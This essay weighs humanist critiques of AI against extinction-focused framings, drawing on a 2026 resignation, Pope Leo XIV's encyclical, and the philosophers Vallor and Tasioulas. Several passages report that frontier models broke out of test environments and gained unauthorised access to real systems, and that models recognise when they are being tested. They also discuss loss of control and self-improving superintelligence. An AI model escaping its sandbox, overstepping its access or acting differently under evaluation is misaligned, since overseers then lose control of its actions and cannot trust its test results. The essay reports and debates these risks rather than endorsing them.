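# Humanist critiques of AI development, and whether they offer a usable alternative to extinction-focused framings

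## What humanist critics object to, and what would count as an alternative

Humanist critiques of AI development are criticisms of the technology, or of the public debate about it, that start from human dignity, flourishing, work and agency. The critics include a pope, secular humanist associations, philosophers and writers on labour. They object that the debate dwells on whether AI will kill everyone and neglects how it already affects people's jobs, friendships, skills and say in decisions. People who put extinction first reply that it would end all of these. Governments, funders and researchers have to choose between these views or combine them, so it matters whether the humanist critics offer an alternative they can act on.

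The dispute came to a head on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. Coxon wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had nothing to gain by talking up Anthropic because he had left two months before any of his shares would vest, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

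Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines suggested. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that he called the safety work at both companies too weak for the pressure around it, but not fake. He said researchers see the hazards and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also held that private companies should not make this decision alone. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. That figure is one person's estimate about an event without precedent, and other serious researchers put it far lower, some at effectively zero. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies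 had signed a letter in July asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

Within a week other writers objected, less to Coxon's sincerity than to the story. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, pointed to fraud and deepfakes instead. On the same day Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption hides the data centres, the uses of AI in war and the executives' growing wealth. Sasha Mudd, in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, doubted that people can make extinction morally real to themselves. In November the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguished AI safety from AI doom.

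Both sides were arguing about systems that had changed quickly. By late 2026 the leading models worked as agents that could plan and carry out long chains of steps on a computer to reach a goal, writing code and using the internet as they went. *Artificial Intelligence and Humanism in Action*, a 2025 essay from Humanist Perspectives, estimated that language models had gone from high-school to PhD level in mathematics, biology, chemistry and coding within five years, and they have improved further since. Over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, Huamani reported. Models also recognise when someone is testing them and reason about it, which Coxon described to Axios as a daily fact of the work. Coxon said that systems that are superhuman across the board would arrive "soon".

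### The extinction-focused framing and its vocabulary

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published the shortest expression of the view that humanist critics object to, a single sentence that begins: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The rest of the sentence sets AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both Turing Award winners, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post from the same day, adds Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, where Coxon would later work. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) summarises a preamble in which the organisers acknowledged a broad range of urgent AI risks but said that people found the most severe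 ones hard to raise, and that a short statement might open up the discussion.

Read literally, the sentence puts extinction from AI among the world's priorities but not above every other harm from AI. The extinction-focused framing goes further by presenting AI chiefly as a possible cause of human extinction, so that preventing this comes first. Much of the disagreement is about whether the sentence leads to that framing in practice. Four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, thought it would. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, written soon after the statement, they argued that calling anything a "global priority" means drawing money and attention away from something else.

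Writers on both sides use the vocabulary of existential risk loosely. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. For example, a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone lived. Coxon and Hubinger were talking specifically about extinction, and Richards and colleagues mostly mean extinction too when they write "existential risk".

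Richards and colleagues somewhat reluctantly adopt a working definition of superintelligence as an AI generally better than humans at almost any cognitive task, because they doubt that scores on a set of tasks capture intelligence. The Humanist Perspectives essay places superintelligence at the top of three levels. Narrow AI, such as a navigation app, does one kind of thing. Artificial general intelligence would learn and reason as flexibly as a person. Superintelligence would be to people as people are to ants. Coxon's phrase "self-improving" refers to the step from general intelligence to superintelligence. Once people can no longer improve the system themselves, they let it improve itself, and each version is better than the last at building the next.

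Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend or value. In a thread that The Code archived, Samuel Marks, who works at Anthropic on supervising very capable models, explained why it remains unsolved. Developers do not program a modern AI system line by line, as they do ordinary software. Their training methods nudge it towards better behaviour, but none does so robustly. The plan, "insofar as there is a plan", is to make today's systems good enough at alignment work to align their successors better than people can align the current ones.

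AI safety research, much of it technical, aims to prevent severe harm from capable AI systems, including loss of human control over them. AI ethics research studies the harms and injustices of AI in use, such as bias, exploitation and lack of accountability. The two communities have grown apart. Richards and colleagues noticed that leading figures in AI ethics had signed neither the 2023 statement nor an open letter of the same period calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. They found the split odd, since both camps want to reduce the risks. Humanist critique overlaps with AI ethics but is broader. For example, a humanist critic would object to an economy in which few people have work worth doing, even if its hiring programs treated every applicant fairly.

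### Who the humanist critics are

Humanist critics of AI can be religious or secular, although in Britain especially "humanist" often refers to an organised non-religious movement. The most prominent religious example is *Magnifica Humanitas*, the 2026 encyclical (a formal teaching letter) of Pope Leo XIV. The National Catholic Register's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’* interprets it as a case for Christian humanism that begins from a natural humanism. A secular example is Humanists International's *Luxembourg Declaration on artificial intelligence and human values* (2025), a set of ten principles that the federation's general assembly adopted. A third strand comes from virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with the character traits that make up a good life. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, who works in this tradition, likened AI in an interview with Nautilus to a mirror that reflects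 human intelligence without having a mind.

Labour-centred critics start with what happens to workers and who is responsible for it. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* is a loose example, since its subject is corporate power in general. It argues that talk of superintelligence turns immediate questions about displaced workers and corporate accountability into abstract puzzles about consciousness and control.

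These strands disagree about where human worth comes from. The Amsterdam Declaration of 2022, a statement of secular humanist belief reproduced in the Humanist Perspectives essay, grounds morality in the capacity of living things to suffer and flourish and holds that it needs no source outside humanity, which no pope could accept. The strands are much closer on policy. Humanists UK's *UK Government urged to adopt humanist AI principles* (2026) welcomed the Pope's warnings and noted that the humanists had published their own framework a year earlier. In the House of Lords debate that prompted the article, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones spoke of a "convergence of values" between liberal humanism and the Anglican and Catholic churches on democratic oversight, transparency and safeguards.

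Humanists need not dismiss the risk of extinction either. The Humanist Perspectives essay (Anthropic's Claude restyled half of it, according to a footnote) expresses as much fear of superintelligence as Coxon does and proposes something like the nuclear treaties to restrain it. In the Luxembourg Declaration, Humanists International calls on governments and business leaders to commit to long-term AI safety research, and names "long-term risks to human survival" among the things to reduce. The dispute is therefore over whether to organise the whole subject around extinction.

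### Three meanings of "alternative"

When critics offer an "alternative" to the extinction-focused framing, the word can mean any of three things, and its meaning tends to shift.

One alternative is to rank the problems differently, as Richards and colleagues do. They place extinction by AI below surveillance, disinformation, military misuse and the effects on labour, because they think extinction is very unlikely and the other harms are already documented. They do not rule extinction out, and they want some research on it to continue. A ranking like this depends on how probable extinction is, so it would be much harder to defend to someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% than to someone who thinks the true figure is one in a million.

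An alternative can also be a different diagnosis of what causes the problems. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025), a scholarly review of the assumptions behind existential-risk arguments, recommends shifting attention from the worst possible consequences to the ways in which societies embed AI, since any future with AI has to grow out of those. Diagnoses of the summer's break-outs differ in this way. An alignment researcher sees evidence that training methods do not yet control what models do, while a critic can see evidence that companies run hazardous tests carelessly. Both may be right, but the first diagnosis calls for technical research and the second for official inspection of the companies. A diagnosis can also hold whatever the odds of extinction are, so Ball can argue in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the real counter-argument concerns the framing rather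 than the numbers.

The last alternative is a different standard of success. If the aim is to prevent extinction, any world in which everybody survives counts as a success. Humanists International instead holds that the ultimate value of AI will lie in its contribution to human happiness, which for individuals could mean more leisure, learning and richer connections with other people. Flourishing, in this sense, means a life going well in several ways, such as health, relationships, purpose, character and understanding, and not only in pleasure or income. Dignity, by contrast, is each person's equal worth, regardless of usefulness, and it limits what anyone may do to them, even to increase overall flourishing. Someone who thinks extinction quite likely can consistently accept this standard, since survival is a condition of flourishing. This makes it the easiest of the three alternatives to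 combine with safety research, but it also gives the least guidance about what to do first.

### What would make it usable

An alternative in any of these senses could be true and still be of little help. A usable framing passes four tests: it settles real decisions, people can check whether it has succeeded, it can win support, and it guards against the worst outcomes. The extinction-focused framing does not automatically pass these tests either. A commentary in Fortune (2026) criticized Coxon for warning of the end of humanity without telling the public what to do about it; he mainly appealed to fellow researchers to consider whether to continue. The July letter on pacing did better because it asked a specific government for specific tools.

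We can judge whether a framing settles decisions by looking at laws and declarations, and at whether anyone acted differently because of them. Philosophical argument also helps, by identifying principles that rule nothing out. A minister can't use "human flourishing" to decide whether to license a given model unless somebody can say what would count against the licence.

Checking success requires records such as employment data, trials with users, and attempts to measure flourishing directly. This gives humanist critics an advantage, because job losses, loneliness and lost skills can be observed, whereas nobody can observe an extinction that did not happen and work out who prevented it. The advantage is limited, however, because some of what the critics want is hard to measure. Humanists International, for example, wants decisions that deeply affect people's lives to stay in human hands.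 A benefits officer who approves every machine recommendation after two seconds meets that standard on paper, so an inspector would need some measure of real judgement to detect the problem.

Evidence of support comes from surveys and experiments on public opinion. A hundred million people seeing a post shows attention rather than support. Agreement among peers and bishops is not enough either. Humanists UK reported that the minister who answered the Lords debate still defended the government's existing "context-based" approach to regulation.

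The hardest test for the critics is whether their approach guards against the worst outcomes. A government might deal with deepfakes, layoffs and biased software and still have nobody watching for a system that escapes control. Richards and colleagues answer that work on probable harms may well prevent extinction, which they consider improbable, because any path to it passes through visible stages, such as a fully automated economy, at which people could step in. Surveys and payroll records cannot confirm this claim, which depends on theories of how ordinary harms and catastrophe connect and on what the models turn out to do.

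The humanist programme and safety research complement each other where pursuing one helps the other, and compete where they need the same scarce resources or call for opposed acts. Richards and colleagues give examples of both. Research on detecting manipulation by AI systems protects people from scams today and would help against a scheming superintelligence later. But the two programmes compete for legislation, because a legislature can pass only so many laws a year. Restricting the open release of AI models, which makes sense if the fear is losing control of AI, may also hinder transparency and efforts to break up monopolies.

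They also claim that prioritizing extinction may weaken work on known harms, while prioritizing known harms does not weaken work on extinction risk. Limited attention alone cannot establish this difference, since an hour spent on deepfakes is also an hour not spent on loss of control. The claim requires that extinction be remote, or that work on present harms would prevent it. Whether attention to one subject actually displaces attention to the other is a separate question, and easier to investigate. Experimenters can show people warnings of extinction and then ask how much they care about present harms, and anyone can count what researchers publish on each subject.

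## Arguments from flourishing, dignity and work

Humanist critics also make a positive case. They argue that a good life consists of more than results, that every person has a worth no calculation may override, and that people need work for more than the wage. The philosophers Shannon Vallor and John Tasioulas have made the most careful arguments about flourishing. The fullest text on dignity and work is *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical Pope Leo XIV released on 25 May 2026. It drew long, sometimes exasperated replies from people who worry about extinction.

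### Flourishing

In September 2023 Vallor gave a keynote at a machine learning conference, just before a talk by Yoshua Bengio, one of the Turing Award winners who had signed the extinction statement. She then asked him why he kept calling AI "superhuman". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) retells the exchange and explains her reasoning.

Vallor argues that being human involves consciousness, feeling, empathy and moral reflection as well as solving problems. Current AI systems solve some problems faster or more accurately than people do, but they feel nothing and have no sense of their place in the world. Because "superhuman" means more than human, anyone who applies the word to such a system has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that solving problems is the only part of being human that counts. Vallor thinks this assumption leads people to value human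 agency and autonomy less, whether the speaker is promoting AI or warning about it. She agrees with Bengio that it is dangerous to put powerful, unreliable systems into critical infrastructure and defence, and that governing them is urgent, but she thinks people can make this case without the word "superhuman".

A religious version of the same argument appears in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence that two Vatican departments issued under Pope Francis. The note observes that computer scientists usually define intelligence by function, so a machine counts as intelligent if it produces the right responses, however it does so. Human intelligence, it argues, involves the whole person, including the body and emotions, as when a friend knows the right word to say. Vallor reaches her conclusion without mentioning souls, so the argument does not depend on theology.

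Bengio could answer that he uses "superhuman" as people do when describing chess programs. These programs beat every grandmaster, but nobody concludes that grandmasters are worth less. The usual definition of superintelligence, as better than people at almost any cognitive task, also describes only performance. A system could meet that definition while being, in Vallor's phrase, "dark inside", and it could still shut down a power grid.

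Her essay's claim, made in May 2024, that the most ordinary human does vastly more than the most powerful AI system has also dated, because agents now do long stretches of skilled work on their own. The contrast now has to rest on inner life and moral understanding rather than on the range of things a system can do. Her claim that talk of superhuman machines lowers people's opinion of one another may well be true, but it is a causal claim, and she cannot establish it by reflecting on the meaning of a word.

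In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas (2022), who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, attacks a preference-based theory of what AI should aim at. His main example is the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose book *Human Compatible* is about AI escaping human control. According to Tasioulas, Russell takes it for granted that the right act is the one that most satisfies human preferences, added up across everyone.

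Tasioulas thinks the objections to maximizing total preference satisfaction are fatal. The total can override anybody's rights. If enough Roman spectators each get a small pleasure from seeing a Christian thrown to the lions, their combined pleasure outweighs the victim's suffering, and the theory requires the killing. Preferences are also poor evidence of what is good for people. They may be racist, misinformed or adapted to oppressive circumstances, as when a girl whose family will never let her study stops wanting to. Ethics includes asking what we should want, and a theory that takes wants as final leaves no room for that question. Tasioulas acknowledges that some philosophers defend revised versions of the theory, but he objects that leading figures in AI treat it as the default, and that governments do much the same when they use national income as a stand-in for welfare.

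Tasioulas's alternative starts from several goods, none of which reduces to the others. In a person's life these include achievement, understanding, friendship and play; in morality, they include justice, fairness, charity and the common good. Some choices among such goods have no best answer. Teaching may suit someone better than surgery, Tasioulas says, but there may still be no single best career for that person, only several that are no worse than the others. Philosophers have a standard test for this. If teaching and journalism were exactly equal in value for someone, a slightly higher salary in teaching would make it the better choice, and often it does not. So neither career is better, yet they are not equal either. Giving each option a single score cannot represent this, because two scores are either equal or one is higher. A system built to maximise a score will therefore choose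 one option as best even when none is.

Tasioulas criticises *Noise*, a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein about unwanted variation in human judgement, for treating bail decisions as predictions of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend. A judge may also consider how serious the charge is and how detention would affect the accused's children. Two judges who weigh these factors differently may both be reasonable, in which case software that removed the difference would not be correcting an error.

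Tasioulas also values how people reach a decision, apart from the result. If software diagnoses cancer more accurately than doctors, most patients will want the software. A robot judge is different, he argues, even if its sentences are less biased than a human's, because citizens under the rule of law answer to one another, and a machine cannot take part in that. His remaining theme is participation. On his view, well-being consists largely in succeeding at worthwhile activities, including self-government. A government could make everybody content by putting a happiness drug in the water supply, but their lives would not be going well, because they would not be doing anything.

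These arguments give little help when the goods conflict. For example, giving like cases like punishments can conflict with letting judges keep their discretion, and Tasioulas says there is no guarantee that one solution will prove superior overall. A court service deciding whether to buy sentencing software would learn from him that it must not hand over the final decision, but not how much weight to give the software's advice. A defender of Russell could add that controlling a machine does not require a complete theory of the good, because a machine that is unsure what people want has reason to let them switch it off, whichever ethical theory is right.

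### Dignity

Leo calls every person's dignity infinite and bases it on the belief that God made human beings in his image. In Catholic teaching this is *ontological* dignity, which a person has simply by existing. It is distinct from moral, social and existential dignity, which conduct and circumstances can damage.

Secular humanists need another foundation for human worth, and Tasioulas explains why it is hard to find. Near the end of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, the robot narrator speculates that people are special because others love them. Tasioulas suspects that this is circular, since the love of others could give someone worth only if those others already had it. It would also mean that unloved people have no worth. Many philosophers appeal instead to reason, which seems to raise people above animals, but Tasioulas recognizes that a machine with general intelligence would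 make that appeal awkward. Leo avoids this difficulty but relies on a premise that non-believers reject.

Leo uses dignity as his standard to criticise what Catholic writers call the technocratic paradigm, the habit of treating efficiency, control and profit as sufficient reasons for a decision. In paragraphs 92 to 94 he says that new technical power can serve good or bad ends, that it needs a new spiritual, ethical and political framework, and that technical progress without moral progress will turn against people. In *RTMH*, a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary on the encyclical, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that nothing here distinguishes AI from any other technology. The complaint is fair, since Leo XIII gave factory owners much the same warning in 1891.

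Paragraphs 102 to 105 address organisations' growing use of AI in decisions that affect people's rights, opportunities, status and freedom. Leo objects that the software has no compassion, mercy, forgiveness or hope that people can change. He argues that when an algorithm selects who is "worthy", officials escape responsibility, vulnerable people lose out and the injustice goes unnoticed. He wants someone to be accountable for every decision, at every stage, and he wants people to be able to challenge it. For example, a parole board might rely on a risk score based on how often men with similar records reoffended. The score would not reflect that a particular man had stopped drinking unless a designer had included that information.

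Mowshowitz replies that law books cannot understand mercy either, yet nobody thinks judges should do without them. He argues that fixed rules often protect the poor better than discretion does, because poor people lack connections and meet more suspicion. His example is American college admissions, where he says the SAT, a standardised test, gives poor students far more places than "holistic" judgement of the whole application. He adds that an AI system can at least take mercy into account, perhaps as well as most people can. In his view, demanding that every decision be open to inspection amounts to a ban on AI decisions, because no human mind meets that standard.

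He has a strong case against one of two claims that Leo treats as one. This is the prediction that vulnerable people do worse under algorithms, which will be false in some settings. Leo also thinks that people are entitled to be judged by someone answerable, which is close to Tasioulas's objection to robot judges. Better results from the software do not refute that claim, but they mean that acting on it can harm people. If human judges in some city give poor defendants longer sentences than an algorithm would, keeping those judges means poor defendants spend more months in prison. A defender of dignity has to say how many extra months would be too many, or find a way to make the judges fairer.

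Paragraph 107 has the most to offer AI policy. Leo writes that aligning AI with human values is not enough if a few people decide what those values are. The companies that train a system currently choose the moral outlook it acquires. As more people come to depend on the system, that outlook becomes what he calls "invisible infrastructure", which affects how they live even though they had no say in it. He therefore wants people to be able to debate the ethical frameworks openly and test them against shared standards of social justice, and he wants politics strong enough to slow things down. Technical success would not remove the problem, because a perfectly aligned system would carry out its makers' morality more faithfully than today's systems do.

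People who agree with Leo about little else accept much of this. In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström counts the concentration of power and the ability to slow or stop AI development among the most central issues. Olah (2026), who spoke at the launch, concedes in the published text, *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, that every leading AI company works under commercial and geopolitical pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing, and needs critics who are free of them. He adds that what character to give an AI model is a question more for the humanities, religion, philosophy and society at large than for computer science.

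Mowshowitz points out that Leo proposes no democratic procedure for choosing an AI's values and asks instead for a process in which "communities" can participate and ask questions. He expects this to lead to obstruction by whichever groups are included. A public vote might choose a cruel morality, so Leo would presumably want rights to limit the vote, but he does not say who would enforce them. Developers also cannot yet reliably give a system any particular morality, so part of the choice Leo wants to share does not exist yet. Safety research would create it, so paragraph 107 complements that research rather than competing with it.

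Häggström also cites two separate analyses and thinks it very likely that an AI system, probably Anthropic's Claude, generated large parts of the encyclical. If he is right, one company's decisions about its model's character may already have shaped a papal text that warns against this kind of influence.

### Work

Much of chapter four is about work. Leo argues that people need work as a daily activity that sustains their dignity, and that state payments are right in an emergency but no substitute. He says unemployment also harms families, and insecure jobs hurt the young in particular. He adds that technology can make the remaining jobs worse by removing the skilled parts and leaving repetitive tasks. Leo welcomes the automation of menial tasks and does not want to preserve every existing job, but he wants governments and companies to protect access to decent work before layoffs begin. He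 would judge businesses partly by the jobs they create. His programme includes retraining, taxation, social protection and industrial policy.

Tasioulas reaches a similar position on secular grounds, and his premises are easier to inspect. He argues that if well-being consists in succeeding at worthwhile activities, people need somewhere to do so, and in modern societies the workplace is one of the main sites. He defines meaningful work as work that uses a person's skill and judgement on something worth doing. Such work also trains people in reasoning and cooperation, which they need as citizens. A universal basic income, which people receive passively, replaces only the wage. Tasioulas adds that the argument holds only if art, friendship, play or religion cannot soon take the place of work for the vast majority of those who lose their jobs.

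Häggström objects that Leo never properly asks whether society should organise itself around wage labour, even when technology could free people from it, and that Leo barely weighs the harms of automation against the two centuries of growth it made possible. Work is indeed different from wage labour. A woman who nurses her father at home is doing meaningful work by Tasioulas's standard, though nobody pays her. The argument from participation shows that people need worthwhile things to do. To conclude that governments should protect jobs, Leo also needs the premise that most people will not find such things outside a job.

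Leo's defence of jobs is plausible at present. A job comes with colleagues, a timetable and a reason to learn something difficult, and few other institutions offer all three to adults who don't seek them out. Wages also give workers some bargaining power that recipients of a state payment lack. But institutions can change, and if the technology works as its makers hope, decades of growing wealth would help them do so. Leo's argument is therefore a good reason not to abolish jobs faster than anything replaces them, but a weaker reason to keep them forever.

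Shakeel Hashim objects in Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) that retraining won't help if AI replaces workers in enough occupations. Retraining works when some occupations shrink while others grow. A typist could become a paralegal because law firms needed paralegals, but she would have no job to train for if AI could do the paralegal's work and that of every other job she might try next. Hashim acknowledges that Leo also mentions new taxes and sharing the wealth globally, but finds no specifics and little urgency. It worried him that Olah, an AI executive, was clearer on the subject than the pope. Olah had told the audience that AI might displace human labour "at very large scale", that supporting displaced workers would then be a moral imperative of historic proportions, and that no mechanism exists for sharing the gains beyond the few wealthy countries where companies develop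 AI.

We have to judge from employment records and forecasts whether displacement on that scale is coming. If it does come, Leo's other remedies have the same difficulty as retraining. A government could order companies to keep people on, but a job that exists only because the law requires it is more like a payment conditional on attendance. Such jobs might still have some worth, since plenty of people grow tomatoes they could buy for less at the supermarket, but those people enjoy the work because they chose it. Mowshowitz, who thinks European labour protections have crippled the continent's economies, would let the jobs go and redistribute the money.

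The humanist standard of success differs most clearly from the others here. In a hypothetical country, machines do everything, nobody is poor, and hardly anyone has anything to do that matters to anybody else. This country has succeeded by the standard of survival and may also have succeeded by the standard of satisfied preferences, especially if people have grown used to living this way. Leo and Tasioulas would both call it a failure. A government that agreed with them would have to start building alternatives to employment well before it needed them.

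### The encyclical's silence about superintelligence

Hashim, Häggström and Mowshowitz could have accepted the economics in the encyclical. Their main complaint is that a document on the dangers of AI does not discuss artificial general intelligence, superintelligence or the possibility that AI might wipe out humanity. Häggström calls the omission "bizarre" in such a wide-ranging document and fears that readers will infer that the risk is too remote to deserve attention. Hashim and Mowshowitz both quote Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, who wanted the Church to consider what people should do as machines replace them as the smartest entities on the planet.

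Häggström thinks the reason lies in paragraph 99, where Leo denies that AI has intelligence in the human sense. Leo writes that the systems imitate some functions of the mind but have no body or experiences, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not understand what they produce. He calls their learning "a form of statistical adaptation". Häggström suggests that this view leads easily to the assumption that AI could never challenge humanity's place at the top. Mowshowitz agrees that the denial lets Leo avoid the subject.

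Häggström also sees a tension with the preceding paragraph, 98, where Leo warns that any statement about AI may soon be out of date, that even the designers have a limited understanding of how their systems work, and that the systems' internal representations remain unknown. It is odd for Leo to then state, without qualification, what the systems do not understand. Olah, who leads a team that studies the inside of these models, reported finding internal states that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief. He said he did not know what that meant, which is roughly the position Leo takes in paragraph 98.

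Häggström admits that the two paragraphs do not quite contradict each other. If understanding requires a body, relationships and a life, we can know that a model lacks understanding without looking inside it. The remark about statistics is weaker. Häggström points out that brains consist of atoms bumping into one another, yet intelligence still emerges. He grants that a pope can answer that people also have souls, a reply he considers mistaken but coherent.

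The denial of machine thought does not explain the silence well, though, because the Vatican had already combined that denial with a warning about existential risk. *Antiqua et Nova*, published sixteen months before the encyclical, held that AI can perform tasks but cannot think, and that even a future general AI that seemed truly intelligent would remain merely functional. The note also mentions general intelligence and superintelligence by name. Its paragraph 101, on weapons, discusses researchers' fear that AI could act in ways that threaten the survival of whole regions or of humanity, and says this danger "demands serious attention". Hashim cites the note as proof that the Church had done better before, along with a warning from Paolo Benanti, a Vatican adviser on AI, that superintelligence must not go ahead without sufficient oversight.

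Leo's later remarks also count against the explanation. On 28 September 2026, reporters on the papal plane asked him about catastrophic risks from AI. He said that he was not in panic mode and slept at night, but that experts' concerns deserved to be taken seriously and were not "fake news", as Winfield reported in *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'*. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken out of tests, so he may have changed his mind about the risks since May, but nothing in the report suggests that he had changed his view on whether machines understand. Olah is also a useful comparison, because he takes the inner states of AI models more seriously than anyone else on the platform that day and did not mention extinction either.

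The logic supports the same conclusion. Whether a system understands what it does is one question, and what it can do is another. Leo himself writes in paragraph 99 that AI often surpasses people in speed and computing power. Tasioulas passes over the same distinction in an endnote, where he complains that Russell's idea of intelligence is so thin that a machine which destroyed humanity to make more paper clips would count as superintelligent. Perhaps it should not count. Everyone would be just as dead. (Tasioulas wrote in 2022 that there was serious doubt whether general AI would emerge in any realistically foreseeable time, a judgement that the years since have treated badly.)

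A weaker version of Häggström's explanation still holds. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will look for danger in the people who use it. The Vatican raised existential risk while discussing autonomous weapons, and in its next paragraph called misuse by malicious people the "more immediate and pressing concern". Leo likewise concentrates on companies, armies and states. This way of thinking makes it easy to leave out a system that pursues aims nobody gave it. The encyclical's genre probably contributed to the omission. Catholic social teaching deals with labour, property and war, and popes write encyclicals to last, which discourages speculation about machines that do not exist yet.

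The silence about extinction therefore looks like an omission. The premises made extinction easy to leave out, but they give reasons to discuss it. Even if goods such as friendship, justice and understanding cannot be added up, one outcome can still be worse than another by being worse in every respect, and extinction is worse than almost any future in every respect that Tasioulas or Leo cares about. A pluralist can rank it near the bottom without a formula. Some of Leo's demands would also offer protection against extinction, though he does not mention this. He forbids anyone to entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to AI. He means decisions in war, but letting a system design its own successor could be irreversible as well.

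### What philosophical argument can settle

These arguments are good at showing that one claim does not follow from another. An AI system can satisfy people's preferences even if their lives are not going well. It can be aligned even if no one had a fair say in what it is aligned to, and it can be dangerous even if it lacks a mind. These conclusions hold whatever the probability of extinction.

Arguments from dignity can justify prohibitions. If people are entitled to a judge who can be held accountable for the sentence, a court may not leave sentencing to software. That conclusion doesn't depend on a cost estimate, although a high enough cost might lead some people to abandon the principle. Aims such as flourishing are harder to use this way because they can be met to different degrees and can conflict with one another. The encyclical is therefore firmest on lethal weapons and vaguest on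 the economy.

These arguments depend on facts that they cannot establish themselves. Vallor needs evidence that a way of talking changes how people treat one another. Tasioulas's case for work depends on whether people who lose their jobs find other things worth doing, and Leo's prediction about algorithms depends on how the poor fare under them. The case for putting extinction first has similar gaps, since it needs a probability of extinction and some reason to think that a given policy would lower it.

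Suppose a government has one team of inspectors, which it can send either to the offices where software decides benefit claims or to the laboratories where companies test whether new models try to escape. Vallor, Tasioulas and Leo give reasons to care about both but no way to choose between them. The choice depends on how many claimants the software wrongs, how likely an escape is, and what the inspectors could do about either.

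## Arguments that extinction talk distracts, speculates or serves the industry

Many humanist critics argue that talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms, that it is guesswork, and that it suits AI companies. For example, a government with one team of inspectors might send it to the AI laboratories simply because everyone is talking about extinction. The critics think something like this is already happening. A few add that some of the people warning of extinction would not mind if machines replaced humanity.

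### Distraction

Richards and colleagues base their version of the distraction argument on limited attention. They argue that public concern gathers on a few subjects because people take cues from one another on what to worry about. They compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which could also end humanity. Governments spend little on preventing a strike because it is unlikely and the money would have to come from more pressing problems.

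Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct a fuller version of the distraction argument from editorials, interviews and blog posts. The first premise is that talk of extinction increases AI hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that does not exist yet. The second premise is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. They ask of each effect whether it is real, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anybody.

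Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but the researchers found no evidence that extinction warnings caused this. Their simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and alarmed people at the same time. Some of the money could also pay for work on present harms. Executives have a lot of influence over AI policy, but powerful companies usually influence policy, and tobacco and energy companies used their influence to play risks down.

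They found little sign that companies were steering discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety, which would be odd if the company benefited from alarm about AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

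These examples are now two years old and out of date. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that September Newsom signed a different law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. The companies have changed more, and it would be hard to repeat today that they seldom talk about future risks. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) defends people who warn about extinction, but he writes that the companies' own warnings have "crescendoed" and now include calls to coordinate a slowdown.

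Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because attention to one risk need not reduce attention to another. They rely on a 2023 blog post by Erich Grunewald, who used Google searches and the funding of ethics organisations to find that interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady while worry about extinction rose. They concede some trade-offs. For example, someone whose main fear is a system that escapes control may see no point in removing bigoted text from training data.

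One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. His affiliation is a reason to check where the paper places the burden of proof, though it does not make the reasoning wrong. The paper's conclusion that the distraction claim lacks support is weaker than a finding that no distraction occurs. Grunewald's figures suggest that interest in AI ethics did not fall, but it might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Better evidence has appeared since, including an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which reading about extinction did not reduce people's concern about present harms.

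Most of these objections don't affect the argument from limited attention, which doesn't assume that extinction talk is hype or that executives are scheming. But extinction talk is a distraction only if it deserves less attention than the issues it displaces, and we can't judge that without some view of how likely extinction is.

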